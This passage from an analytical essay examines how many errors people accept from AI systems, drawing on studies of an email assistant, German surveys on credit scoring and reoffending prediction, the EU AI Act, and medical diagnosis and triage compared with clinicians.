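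People with the miss-prone version may also have liked their assistant less partly because they had more to do. They had 13 meetings to arrange, 8 of them by hand, while the other group had 7, with 2 by hand. Moving the threshold of a single system would have changed the errors without changing the number of requests. The perceived accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because the scale ran from "never correctly detects meetings" to "always". Someone who took that literally would report recall, the share of meeting requests the assistant detected, which was much lower in the miss-prone version. The difference in acceptance doesn't depend on this wording.

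Both versions were right about half the time. The one prone to false alarms highlighted 71% of the real requests, but also 62% of the emails that contained none, so its highlights were of little use in finding requests. People still rated it 5.65 out of 7. By contrast, the highest error rates that Germans said they would accept for credit scoring and similar tasks averaged 5% to 7%. Some of the difference must come from the setting, since the emails weren't the participants' own and the whole session took about ten minutes. But it probably also matters that errors do little harm, because the user of an email assistant reads the emails anyway and makes the final decision.

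Programmers reason in much the same way. In *Perfection Not Required?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021) interviewed 11 software engineers at IBM about a model that translates code between programming languages. In its developers' tests of translation from Java to Python, the model's top suggestion was right only 35% of the time. The engineers worried about the quality of the code, but less than one might expect, because colleagues would review and test it before it went into a product, as they do with code written by people. The engineers were willing to accept the error rate left after checking, which could be far below the model's 65%.

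### Telling people what to expect

Kocielnik and colleagues also tested three ways of preparing people for the assistant's mistakes, all shown before the task:

- An accuracy indicator, which was a half-filled gauge with the figure 50%.
- An explanation with four example sentences, showing which words the assistant looks for and how confident it is that each sentence is a meeting request. In one example it wrongly rejects "Can we discuss in the morning?"
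- A slider running from fewer highlights, with the risk of missing some requests, to more highlights, with the risk of marking other sentences.

A first experiment tested whether the designs changed expectations. It had 150 participants, of whom 116 passed the attention check. People who read in the indicator that the assistant was right half the time still expected an accuracy of about 68% on average, compared with 79% among those who didn't see the indicator. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) found similar optimism. People expected an AI system to improve their performance even after reading a negative description of it, and a replication with 95 people found the same. The other two designs also had the intended effects. The explanation made people feel that they understood the assistant better (5.9 against 5.4 out of 7), and the slider made them feel more in control (5.6 against 4.7).

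The main experiment tested whether this preparation made people more accepting. The researchers left out everyone who had seen a combination of designs, because those groups had been more favourable to the assistant from the start. The remaining 163 people had seen one design or none.

| Average acceptance, before and after use | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 6.07 → 6.02 | 5.38 → 4.56 |
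| One of the three designs | 5.66 → 5.57 | 5.52 → 5.23 |

Preparing people made no significant difference across the two versions combined. With the version prone to false alarms, acceptance hardly fell, so preparation had little to prevent. With the version prone to misses, preparation reduced the fall from about 0.8 points to 0.3, a statistically significant difference. It makes sense that a warning would help only when the system turns out worse than expected, but the finding comes from one half of a small sample, with 23 unprepared people and 58 prepared ones.

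In that half, the slider did best. Acceptance fell by 0.17 points among people who had seen it, compared with 0.81 among the unprepared. The indicator had a weaker effect that fell short of statistical significance, and the explanation had no significant effect. The groups were too small to rank the designs, with 16 people in the indicator group and 18 in the slider group, and the differences between designs were not significant. The slider's advantage may also have little to do with better settings. People were randomly assigned a version of the assistant, so moving the slider apparently gave them a sense of control without changing the mistakes it made.

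Explanations also had no detectable effect on trust in the handwritten-digit program. They were quite different from the email assistant's explanation, though, because they accompanied every answer instead of describing the system once in advance.

Among unprepared people, those with the false-alarm version ended up about 1.5 points more accepting than those with the miss-prone version, roughly twice the gain from preparation. Some of that difference reflects the heavier workload, but it suggests that developers should fix the balance of errors before relying on preparation. Preparation also made people more content with a poor assistant, but they handled the emails no more accurately than the others and not significantly faster. Preparation may still help, because people who expect too much may stop using a system. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that marketing draws people to AI assistants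 and that many become frustrated or give up when the assistants fall short.

### Later tests of the same ideas

Later researchers have studied these questions in virtual reality, where a headset that recognises hand gestures can react to an accidental movement or ignore a deliberate one. *XR Input Error Mediation for Hand-Based Input* (2023) examines how much trouble people think such errors cause, and how this affects their preferences for on-screen aids that let them clarify what they meant. It finds that these preferences depend on the task and the context.

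Written scenarios may not convey how tiresome an error is to fix. *Investigating Cross-Modal Approaches for Evaluating Error Acceptability of a Recognition-Based Input Technique* (2022) compared text descriptions, videos and a touchscreen simulation of faulty gesture recognition. The videos conveyed well how the errors unfold, but only the interactive simulation reproduced the effort and frustration. If people dislike misses because of the effort needed to recover from them, a survey could make people look too lenient towards errors that take work to correct. This bias would run in the opposite direction to the gap that Kay and colleagues found with rain forecasts.

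*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) used choices instead of ratings. Ten people compared classifiers, and software inferred from their choices how much weight each person put on true positives (real cases that the classifier flags) and true negatives (non-cases that it doesn't flag). Four of them put 86% to 88% of the weight on true positives, and the weights agreed with 87% to 100% of the choices these four made in 15 further comparisons. This method improves on the survey of Kay and colleagues by counting true negatives and by estimating a separate weight for each person, since a single α for a whole group can hide disagreement.

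*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that the balance between misses and false alarms matters in real work. In the study, 78 professional annotators spent a total of 3,466 hours preparing videos for anonymisation. Some worked without AI, some with a "restrained" AI that had high precision, and some with a "zealous" AI that had high recall. Those with the zealous AI finished sooner and overlooked less. In this job a miss can expose somebody's identity, and finding what the AI has missed takes more effort than rejecting a wrong suggestion. The study measured performance rather than acceptance, but it supports the idea that users of the email assistant had good reason to prefer false alarms.

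### Errors that people notice

Mistakes of the same kind can make very different impressions, depending on how easy the case was. *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, a 2023 paper, tested this with a program that classified 30 sentences and got 8 wrong, an accuracy of 73%. When the mistakes fell on easy sentences, people estimated its accuracy at only 66%. A developer could therefore improve a system's reputation by removing its mistakes on easy cases, even if the error rate hardly changed.

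People may not notice misses. Kay and colleagues told people how many events the system had missed, and people doing the email task had to go through every message, so they could find the missed requests themselves. But many real systems show users only what they have flagged. *High Recall, Small Data* (2024) recounts a study by Blair and Maron in which legal professionals searched collections of documents. The searchers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but random samples put the average at 20%. They accepted a miss rate of about 80% because they didn't know it was that high.

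Designers may well be right that false alarms hurt a product's reputation more than misses do when users can't see the misses. Kocielnik and colleagues give the example of a film recommender, whose users see every bad suggestion but never learn which good films it left out. A developer who tunes such a system to please its users will tend to accept more misses, whether or not the users would agree to that if they could count them.

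## Credit scoring and reoffending: the error ceilings the German public states

People who use an email assistant can notice some of its mistakes, but someone with an undeservedly low credit score may only hear that the flat has gone to another applicant. So researchers mostly have to ask people what error rate they would accept from systems that judge them. Rebitschek and colleagues asked 3,086 people in what they describe as the first representative study of its kind.

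### Four predictions and two kinds of error

The respondents belong to the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. Interviewers visit people at home and read the questions aloud, which reaches people an online survey would miss. The part about errors took eight minutes and began with an example about security scanners to explain the two ways a classification can be wrong.

All respondents first answered questions about the Schufa, the credit agency that scores nearly every adult in Germany. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to answer questions about computer programs that predict whether an offender will reoffend, whether an applicant suits a job and whether an insured person lives healthily. The other half answered the same questions about human experts, such as a personnel manager.

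The reoffending questions for the first half concerned COMPAS, a program used in American courts. Interviewers asked people to imagine 100 offenders who are at risk of reoffending and to guess how many of them the program mistakenly assesses as not at risk. They then asked for a ceiling, the most such mistakes the person would accept. A second pair of questions was about 100 offenders who are not at risk.

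On average, people guessed that algorithms get 20% to 30% of cases wrong, and they would accept 5% to 7%. The gap was similar for all four predictions:

| Prediction | A miss | A false alarm | Guess minus ceiling, misses | Guess minus ceiling, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | An insolvent person passes as solvent | A solvent person counts as insolvent | 14 points | 14 points |
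| Reoffending | A future reoffender counts as safe | A safe offender counts as a risk | 21 points | 18 points |
| Job suitability | A suitable applicant is overlooked | An unsuitable applicant passes | 17 points | 17 points |
| Healthy living | A healthy life counts as unhealthy | An unhealthy life passes as healthy | 16 points | 17 points |

The person being judged suffers from false alarms in the first two rows and from misses in the last two.

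### Algorithms and experts

Respondents didn't hold algorithms to a consistently different standard from people. They expected job algorithms to overlook about 5 fewer suitable applicants per 100 than personnel managers do, and accepted somewhat fewer errors from the algorithms. For healthy living, they expected the algorithm to make 1 to 2 more errors per 100 than a human adviser. In the reoffending task, false alarms seemed a little less acceptable from a program than from an expert. These differences are statistically detectable because the sample is large, but most explain 1% or less of the variation in the answers.

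Age made a clearer difference. People over 29 would accept 1 or 2 more errors per 100 from a human than from an algorithm, while younger people would accept about 4 more from the algorithm.

Many respondents seem to have named the error rate they would like to see, and would probably put up with a much higher one. They thought that experts make about as many mistakes as algorithms, so by their own estimates neither comes close to an acceptable error rate. Taken literally, their answers would mean that nobody should screen job applicants, which people presumably don't believe.

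### Unemployment, income and age

The ceilings varied slightly with people's circumstances, often in line with their own interests. People who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more willing to accept an algorithm rating unsuitable applicants as suitable, an error that could get them a job. Older people were less willing to accept it overlooking suitable applicants. Both associations are weak, with standardised coefficients of 0.15 in size, so a difference of one standard deviation in the characteristic goes with a difference of 0.15 standard deviations in the ceiling.

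In credit scoring, people with higher household incomes accepted fewer errors of both kinds, and older people accepted fewer missed defaulters. The youngest respondents and those with household incomes of up to €1,500 a month both expected and accepted the most errors. Poorer people's greater tolerance is a little surprising, since they probably have more to fear from a bad score. They may have become used to a system they believe is inaccurate.

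For reoffending, older and richer people accepted fewer false alarms, and women and richer people accepted fewer misses. The researchers didn't find the corresponding patterns for job suitability and reoffending when a human expert made the judgment, and they wonder why. There may be no difference to explain, because an association can be significant in one half of the sample and not in the other, yet be about the same size in both. Several of these associations are also small enough that a few could be flukes.

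### Do people underestimate the errors?

To compare the guesses with real systems, Rebitschek and colleagues converted each person's two guesses into an AUC, the area under the curve of sensitivity against false alarms. They drew the curve as two straight lines, which makes the AUC equal to one minus the average of the two error rates. Guesses of 20% misses and 20% false alarms therefore give an AUC of 0.80.

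The Schufa reported an AUC of 0.81 for its credit score for banks, and respondents guessed 0.80 on average. For COMPAS, Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret, who worked for the company that developed the program, measured 0.68 in 2009, and respondents guessed 0.75 on average. The claim in the paper's title, that people underestimate the errors, is well supported for reoffending, where 61% overestimated the program's accuracy by more than 0.05. It is less well supported for credit scoring, where 45.5% overestimated the accuracy, 33.0% underestimated it, and the average guess was nearly exact.

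However, the straight lines understate the real systems' error rates. With straight lines, an AUC of 0.81 corresponds to 19% errors of each kind, compared with 27% in the bell-curve model. For COMPAS, the figures are 32% and 37%. Under the bell-curve model, an average guess of 20% for credit scoring is too optimistic after all.

People who overestimated the Schufa's accuracy were more likely to have a college degree. Those who underestimated it had less education, about €500 less monthly household income and more past unemployment. Rebitschek and colleagues suspect that educated people read more exaggerated stories about what AI can do, though the survey didn't ask about reading habits.

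Schufa's AUC of 0.81 is for an older score. The agency introduced a new one on 17 March 2026, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*.

### Why neither score can meet the ceilings

Suppose a program misses 6% of future reoffenders and wrongly flags 6% of other offenders, which is about what the public would accept. For a randomly chosen pair of one future reoffender and one other offender, the program has a 94% chance of flagging the first and a 94% chance of not flagging the second, so it does both in 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 88% of pairs. The reoffender has the higher score in all of those pairs, because only the reoffender's score is above the threshold. The AUC is the share of all pairs in which the reoffender has the higher score, so it must be at least 0.88.

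This holds however the scores are distributed. The two systems have AUCs of 0.81 and 0.68, so no threshold keeps either one within both ceilings at once.

How badly they fail depends on the shape of the scores. The following figures assume two bell curves of equal width. For COMPAS, the distance between the peaks is then

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.68) \approx 0.66$$

where Φ⁻¹ gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given share lies. To miss only 6% of reoffenders, the threshold has to sit 1.55 standard deviations below their peak. That is 0.89 below the peak of those who won't reoffend, and 81% of them lie above it.

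| Under the bell-curve assumption | COMPAS (AUC 0.68) | Schufa score (AUC 0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms if misses are held to 6% | 81% | 62% |
| Misses if false alarms are held to 6% | 81% | 62% |
| Each error rate if the two are equal | 37% | 27% |

To respect both ceilings in this model, a score would need an AUC of about 0.99.

In the data that Rebitschek and colleagues use for COMPAS, 306 of 1,000 offenders reoffend within four years. To miss only 6% of these reoffenders, the program would have to flag 288 of them along with 565 of the 694 people who don't reoffend. Only 34% of the flags would be right, compared with 31% if people were flagged at random. If a court kept all 853 flagged people in prison, the other 147 would go free. If false alarms were instead held to 6% of the people who don't reoffend, the program would flag only 57 of the 306 reoffenders.

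The accuracy of COMPAS is also hard to measure, because the statistics count people as reoffenders only if they were arrested again. Some of its apparent false alarms may be reoffenders whom the police never caught.

### Is a quarter of the flags right, or 63%?

Rebitschek and colleagues also calculated what share of a credit score's flags would be right if it made exactly as many mistakes as people accept. At the average ceilings, a score applied to 1,000 people would flag 20 of the 21 defaulters and wrongly flag 58 reliable customers, so about 26% of its flags would be right. But the paper gives this share, the required precision, as 63%.

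Both figures are correct. The researchers calculated the precision that each respondent's answers imply and then averaged the results, and the average of many ratios can be far from the ratio of the averages. For example, two respondents might both want the score to catch 20 of the 21 defaulters. One accepts no false alarms, which implies a precision of 100%. The other accepts false alarms for 12% of reliable customers, or about 117 people, which implies a precision of 15%. The average of the two precisions is 57%, but a score with their average false-alarm ceiling, 6%, would have a precision of about 25%.

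For the precision implied by each person's answers to average 63%, at least a quarter of respondents must have implied a precision above 50%. With so few defaulters, those respondents must accept no more than 2 false alarms per 100. The average ceiling of about 6% therefore combines people who want almost no false alarms with others who would allow many more. For reoffending, which is much more common, the two methods nearly agree. Averaging the precision implied by each person's answers gives 91%, and using ceilings of 6% for both errors gives 87%.

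The 63% describes what individual respondents demand on average. The 26% is more useful for a credit agency, which can't give each citizen a separate error rate and would end up with that figure if it adopted the average ceilings.

### Did the first question shape the second?

Interviewers always asked for the guess before the ceiling. People often stay close to a number they have just considered, which psychologists call anchoring. If that happened here, guesses of 20% to 30% raised the ceilings, and people who hadn't guessed first would have been even stricter. The order could also have lowered the ceilings, because someone who has just guessed 25% may take a question about the most they would accept as a prompt to name a lower number.

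People who expected more errors also accepted more, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 depending on the question. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would a sensible belief that harder tasks deserve more leniency. Even the highest correlation leaves more than 80% of the variation in the ceilings unexplained, and the ceilings level off at about 20% however many errors people expect. To measure the effect of question order, the researchers would have had to ask some people for the ceiling first.

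A different order probably would not have produced ceilings that the real systems could meet. In the bell-curve model, the ceilings for COMPAS would have to be six times as high for it to meet them.

### Do people know what they are asking for?

The questions are clearer than most because they use counts out of 100 people instead of percentages and specify exactly which people those are. But they leave out the base rate and the trade-off between misses and false alarms. As with the imaginary rain forecasts, people may also be stricter in their answers than they would be in practice.

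The missing base rate may explain why people accept more false alarms than misses in credit scoring. Rebitschek and colleagues find this odd because 98% of Germans don't default and so can only suffer a false alarm. They suggest that people fear harm to the economy more than harm to themselves. But the two ceilings are close together as percentages. The difference becomes large, 58 people against 1, only when the ceilings are applied to 979 reliable customers and 21 defaulters, and the respondents never saw those numbers.

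Some of the wording is also ambiguous. An offender "at risk" of reoffending might not reoffend, so a respondent could think that some wrong predictions are natural. The researchers acknowledge this and conclude that the survey may have underestimated how many errors people expect and accept. But wording that makes errors seem natural would more plausibly have raised the answers. The researchers also worry that some people took a "suitable" applicant to mean one of the best applicants. About one person in ten gave no ceiling for credit scoring, and slightly more gave none for the other tasks. If those people skipped the question because it confused them, the averages leave out some of the least certain respondents.

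A better survey would show people what their answers imply, for example that a ceiling of 6% for missed reoffenders means keeping in prison four in five of the offenders who would not reoffend, and then ask whether they want to change their answers. The existing answers are good evidence that the public would like far fewer errors than it believes it is getting, but weak evidence that people would reject a system that makes more errors than they say they would accept.

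### Who decides what is "appropriate"

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it sets no maximum error rate. In practice the developer, whom the Act calls the provider, sets the threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the provider chooses the measures of accuracy, justifies them in the technical documentation and, in most cases, assesses its own compliance. Some systems need approval from an outside body. National authorities monitor systems on the market and can impose fines of up to €15 million.

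According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026), what counts as appropriate depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. This standard is very different from the public's. If the best available program for predicting reoffending has an AUC of 0.68, its developer can argue that it meets the state of the art, even though its error rates are several times what people say they would accept. An authority could reply that the state of the art isn't good enough for deciding who stays in prison. No court has yet ruled on this.

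Technical standards are unlikely to set an acceptable error rate. Developers who follow the official European standards can presume that they comply with the corresponding rules, but the standards bodies have missed two deadlines. By October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management and were still working on the rest, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy to set procedures for choosing and documenting measures, and to leave the acceptable error rate to providers and, ultimately, the authorities.

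Frohnapfel and colleagues raise a problem that no overall ceiling can solve. Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but make their mistakes on different people, so whether an applicant gets a loan may depend on which model the developer happened to pick. They propose training a set of such models and reporting a "conflict ratio" for each person, the share of models that disagree with the majority, which runs from 0 when all the models agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. A bank could then send the disputed cases to a human. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that reporting the ratio would help developers comply with the Act, which asks for accuracy figures for "specific persons or groups of persons", though a developer could answer that figures for groups are enough.

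None of these accuracy duties apply yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for many high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The accuracy requirement now starts on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as credit assessment, employment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already on the market may have longer because the Act gives them a grace period, and the amendment clarifies its scope (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

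Until then, people with a bad credit score have to rely mainly on data protection law, which gives them rights over individual decisions but sets no limit on the error rate. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a score counts as an automated decision if it largely determines whether someone gets a contract. The person can then demand a human review and contest the result, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) by vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations. From November 2026, a new German law on scoring adds rules on transparency and on the data that credit agencies may use.

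Schufa calls its new score the first completely transparent one in the world. It adds up points for twelve criteria, and consumers see the same number as the bank. Schufa's explanation of the points includes no error rate. Complaints that vzbv collected between March and May 2026 suggest that seeing the criteria doesn't necessarily make people accept the result. Some people objected that they lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper bank account. One man with more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts scored 695 out of 999. Advisers picked out these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how common such scores are. A single score also can't show whether it is an error, since even a good scoring system will give some reliable people low marks. vzbv wants lawmakers to explain, among other things, how they will ensure that the scoring models are valid.

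## Medical diagnosis: whether AI must beat clinicians

When a hospital in Copenhagen began using an AI program to diagnose arthritis from knee X-rays, the program misread the first patient's X-ray. The radiology department had spent almost a year planning the change, and the team were surprised at how sceptical a single mistake made them. The program had an error rate of 13% in an earlier test, so an early mistake was not very surprising. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team then asked their colleagues how many mistakes they would accept.

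At a morning conference in February 2022, staff used their phones to answer what error rate they would accept from radiologists and radiographers reporting on knee arthritis, and what rate they would accept from AI models.

| | Errors that 44 staff would accept, on average | Errors measured in research |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11.3% | 10% to 14% |
| AI | 6.8% | 13% |

The staff would accept about the actual human error rate from people, but only about half of this program's error rate from AI. An error here means a disagreement with expert readers, who sometimes disagree with each other. The questions also didn't separate misses from false alarms.

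This was an informal poll in one department, taken after the program's bad start, and the respondents included secretaries and administrators. Everyone answered the question about people first, so some may have picked their number for AI by comparison. Lenskjold and colleagues also left out one person, who would accept errors in 30% of cases from people and 80% from AI. That answer may well be a slip, but including it shrinks the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3. Judging by the published averages, it also raises the p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if staff held both to the same standard) from 0.002 to about 0.07, which most researchers would not call significant.

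### Chest pain: 84 emergencies caught out of 100

A Swedish survey has a much better sample. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) mailed questionnaires to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults, and 45% of the physicians and 31% of the other adults replied. The questionnaire described three tasks: deciding which patients with chest pain need emergency care, deciding which patients with sore throats do, and detecting heart attacks on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Respondents read how well humans do each task, then said how many cases an AI system should be allowed to miss or to refer needlessly.

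| Chest pain | Nurse | Physicians' demand of AI | Public's demand of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred, of 100 real emergencies | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Wrongly referred, of 100 other patients | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups also demanded more than human performance for sore throats and ECGs.

To meet these demands, an AI system would have to be much better than the nurse at telling emergencies from other cases. In the bell-curve model, the distance between the two peaks is the difference between two points on a standard bell curve, one for the share of emergencies referred and one for the share of other patients referred. For the nurse, that gives

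$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(0.84) - \Phi^{-1}(0.66) \approx 0.99 - 0.41 = 0.58$$

which is an AUC of 0.66. The physicians' demand needs a d′ of 1.64, or an AUC of 0.88. A nurse who simply became more cautious couldn't satisfy them, because catching 95 emergencies would mean wrongly referring 86 of the 100 other patients.

No finite d′ can meet the public's demand to catch 100% of emergencies, because a bell curve never reaches zero and some emergencies will always fall below the threshold. But if "100" means 99.5% rounded up, the required AUC is 0.97, which is high but not absurd.

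These demands allow many errors, even though they sound strict. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients with chest pain have a real emergency. A system that just met the physicians' demand would miss 5 of them and wrongly refer 450 of the other 900, so it would be wrong about 45% of all patients. The Germans who stated ceilings for credit scoring and similar predictions would accept only 5% to 7%. But the Swedes had read that a nurse wrongly refers two thirds of the patients who don't need it, and wrongly referring 50 in 100 looks like an improvement on that.

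Both groups set the same limit on wrong referrals, so the public is asking for a better system rather than a different balance of errors. The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* instead attributes the difference between the groups to how they weigh a missed case against an unnecessary examination. The figures are probably medians, since the public's mean could be 100 only if nobody accepted a single miss. The median limits on misses and wrong referrals may come from different people, and perhaps few individuals would set exactly both.

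The survey also does not establish a double standard, because it compares what people demand of AI with what nurses achieve, and respondents might well want nurses to do better too. The Copenhagen poll, despite its faults, asked what people would accept from each.

Swedish physicians seem less strict in practice than in their answers. Just over seven in ten had tried AI chatbots, though few used them for clinical decisions. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson and Holmén, 2026) reports an earlier survey of 357 physicians, some of whom consulted unauthorised AI tools for a second opinion, for instance on rare cases. These tools had not passed the checks required of medical devices. The physicians' behaviour may still be consistent with their answers, because a doctor can ignore a bad second opinion, whereas a patient may be sent home if a triage system misses their condition.

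### Patients who ranked whole packages

In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026) asked patients to weigh errors against other features of a service. Macular disease damages central vision, and doctors use regular eye scans to decide whether some patients need more injections. Members and subscribers of the Macular Society, a British charity, ranked 13 versions of a service for making this decision from best to worst. The versions differed in who read the scan first, how often the decision was wrong, how long the result took, and whether a second reader checked it. The researchers used the rankings to calculate a score for each option, a method called conjoint analysis.

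| Feature | Average score of each option |
|---|---|
| Error rate | 5%: 0.86; 10%: 0.07; 20%: −0.93 |
| Second reader | human: 0.90; AI: 0.74; none: −1.65 |
| Time to result | one day: 0.20; two days: 0.10; four days: −0.30 |
| First reader | human: 0.01; AI: −0.01 |

On average, the 181 people who finished the task hardly cared whether a human or an AI read the scan first. Between error rates of 5% and 10%, each percentage-point drop raises a service's score by about 0.16, so an AI reader would need an error rate only 0.15 percentage points lower than a human reader's to score equally. Adding a human check to a service without one raises the score by 2.55, compared with 1.79 for cutting the error rate from 20% to 5%. An AI check raises it by nearly as much as a human one.

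People may have disagreed more than the averages suggest. When the researchers calculated how much each feature mattered to each person, the choice of a human or an AI as first reader accounted for 10.9% on average, even though the two options had almost equal scores. Some people probably preferred a human and about as many preferred an AI, but random inconsistency in a difficult ranking task would also produce a figure above zero. In written comments, a consistent minority felt that humans should make decisions about humans.

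It is also unclear what people thought the second check would do. If the error rate described the first reading, a check would catch some of the mistakes, so people who wanted one were in effect asking for fewer errors. If the rate described the final decision, a check could only reassure them.

Of the 374 people who responded, 193 didn't complete the survey, and those who did were volunteers with an unusual interest in the subject. They couldn't refuse a service, so we can't tell from the rankings whether even a 5% error rate is acceptable. Clinton and colleagues tested 5%, 10% and 20% partly because of the Copenhagen figures, which came from only 44 people at a morning conference.

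The patients seem much less concerned about AI than the Copenhagen staff were. One possible reason is that the patients saw the error rate for each version of the service, so an AI reader with 5% errors was as accurate as a human with 5% errors. The Copenhagen staff had to set a limit for a technology whose future mistakes they couldn't foresee. If so, much of the staff's stricter standard comes from doubt about the AI's true error rate.

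### Reasons for a stricter standard

That doubt can be reasonable. Mazurowski (2021), in *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?*, argues that because people don't understand how AI reaches its decisions, they can't easily predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software always gives an answer and never returns "I don't know." A hospital that wants a true error rate below 11% may therefore be right to demand a measured rate well below that. But it should reduce this safety margin as it collects results from its own patients. Mazurowski adds that people trust radiologists too much, even though radiologists' biases are well documented and they can't fully explain their decisions either. He thinks expectations of both should be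 similar.

AI can also repeat a mistake on a large scale. Most approved medical programs are "locked": they don't change with use and give the same answer to the same X-ray every time. Suppose 100 hospitals have 100 patients each, and readers' error rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If each hospital has its own reader, good and bad readers largely cancel out, and the total will nearly always be between 900 and 1,100 errors. If all the hospitals use one program whose error rate is equally uncertain, the expected total is still 1,000, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 200 to 1,800. Anyone who particularly fears a disaster therefore has reason to be stricter with the program. But once someone finds a mistake in the program, the developer can correct it for all 100 hospitals, which is much harder with 100 radiologists.

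Repeated mistakes also make second checks less useful. The macular patients valued a check by an AI almost as much as one by a human, but an AI that tends to miss the same things as the first reader would fail to catch many of that reader's errors.

UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises an argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because somebody has to weigh the patient's circumstances and take responsibility for the outcome. This is a reason to keep a doctor in charge, but it doesn't help set an acceptable error rate for the program that advises the doctor, since it would apply equally to a program that was never wrong. Liability, however, gives doctors a personal reason to demand a lower error rate, because they may have to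 answer for the program's mistakes but not for harm caused by not using it.

Lenskjold and colleagues suspect that staff find it easier to forgive a colleague, who has built up goodwill and learns from mistakes, than a program, which is "the asocial guy in the room". This may explain the gap in their poll, but goodwill doesn't justify it, because a wrong diagnosis harms the patient just as much whoever makes it. The difference in learning does justify some of the gap. A hospital can tolerate a trainee's errors partly because the trainee will make fewer next year, while a locked program won't improve until its developer updates it. Lenskjold and colleagues also hope that explanations will make people trust AI more, but they didn't test this, and in the handwritten-digit experiments explanations had no detectable effect on trust.

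### What a strict standard turns away

The main argument against a stricter standard is that it can deny patients a better tool. *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion* pools studies of a type of stroke in which a clot blocks a major artery in the brain. On plain CT scans, expert readers find 62% of these blockages and wrongly flag 14% of other patients. AI that combines the scan with clinical information finds 81% and wrongly flags 8%. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a blockage, the results would be:

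| Per 1,000 patients | Expert readers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed blockages | 76 | 38 |
| False alarms | 112 | 64 |

A hospital that required an AI to miss no strokes would reject this one and keep clinicians who miss twice as many. The estimates are uncertain (the AI's sensitivity could plausibly be from 64% to 92%), but the same reasoning applies to any system that has both fewer missed cases and fewer false alarms than clinicians.

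*AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women in which AI read the mammograms first. Screening found 29% more cancers without more false alarms. Blackstone, a physician, criticises radiologists who want AI to do their paperwork but not read images, arguing that cancers are missed during the reading.

An AI system that is no better than a doctor can still be useful. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* mentions easier workloads and wider access to care as benefits. The Copenhagen department wanted to free its radiologists for harder cases. Where there are too few radiologists, the alternative to a slightly worse reading may be a long wait. In Britain, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes requiring evidence that AI working without a radiologist meets, but doesn't necessarily exceed, the professional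 standard for human reports.

The acceptable error rate depends on which clinician the AI has to match. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of Australian dermatologists said that AI's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist. Most patients don't see the best dermatologist, so a program slightly worse than the best could still improve many people's care. According to *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, many people, including some clinicians, judge an AI system's credibility by how often it agrees with clinicians. AI can never outperform clinicians by this measure, because disagreeing with a clinician lowers its score even when the AI is right.

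The case for permanently holding AI to a stricter standard than clinicians seems weak. Hospitals have good reason to be cautious at first, because a new system's errors are not yet well understood and could be repeated widely. But neither concern justifies rejecting a system that, on the hospital's own patients, has made fewer and less harmful errors than the staff.

### Can current systems meet the demands?

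The Swedish physicians' standard of 95 emergencies caught and 50 wrong referrals is a rough yardstick for other triage tasks. *Current landscape and research gaps in artificial intelligence for ophthalmic nursing* reports on a program that sorts patients with eye emergencies. 2 Minute Medicine's *ai symptom checker could help emergency doctors prioritize patients* reports on a program tested with nearly 3,000 cases from three Swedish hospitals. Because each program operates at its own threshold, the last column gives the bell-curve model's estimate of how many patients each would wrongly flag if it caught 95% of real cases.

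| | Real cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged if it caught 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, chest pain | 84% | 66% | 86% |
| Nurses, eye emergencies | 96.4% | 74.9% | 70% |
| AI, eye emergencies | 94.5% | 57.6% | 59% |
| Expert readers, stroke scans | 62% | 14% | 60% |
| AI, Swedish emergency departments | 84.8% | 23.9% | 46% |
| AI, stroke scans | 81% | 8% | 26% |

In this model, two of the three AI systems would meet the physicians' demand, and none of the humans would. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in difficulty and the Swedish physicians were not asked about eyes or strokes. The stroke figure is the least certain, because it assumes that the model holds at a threshold far from the one researchers tested.

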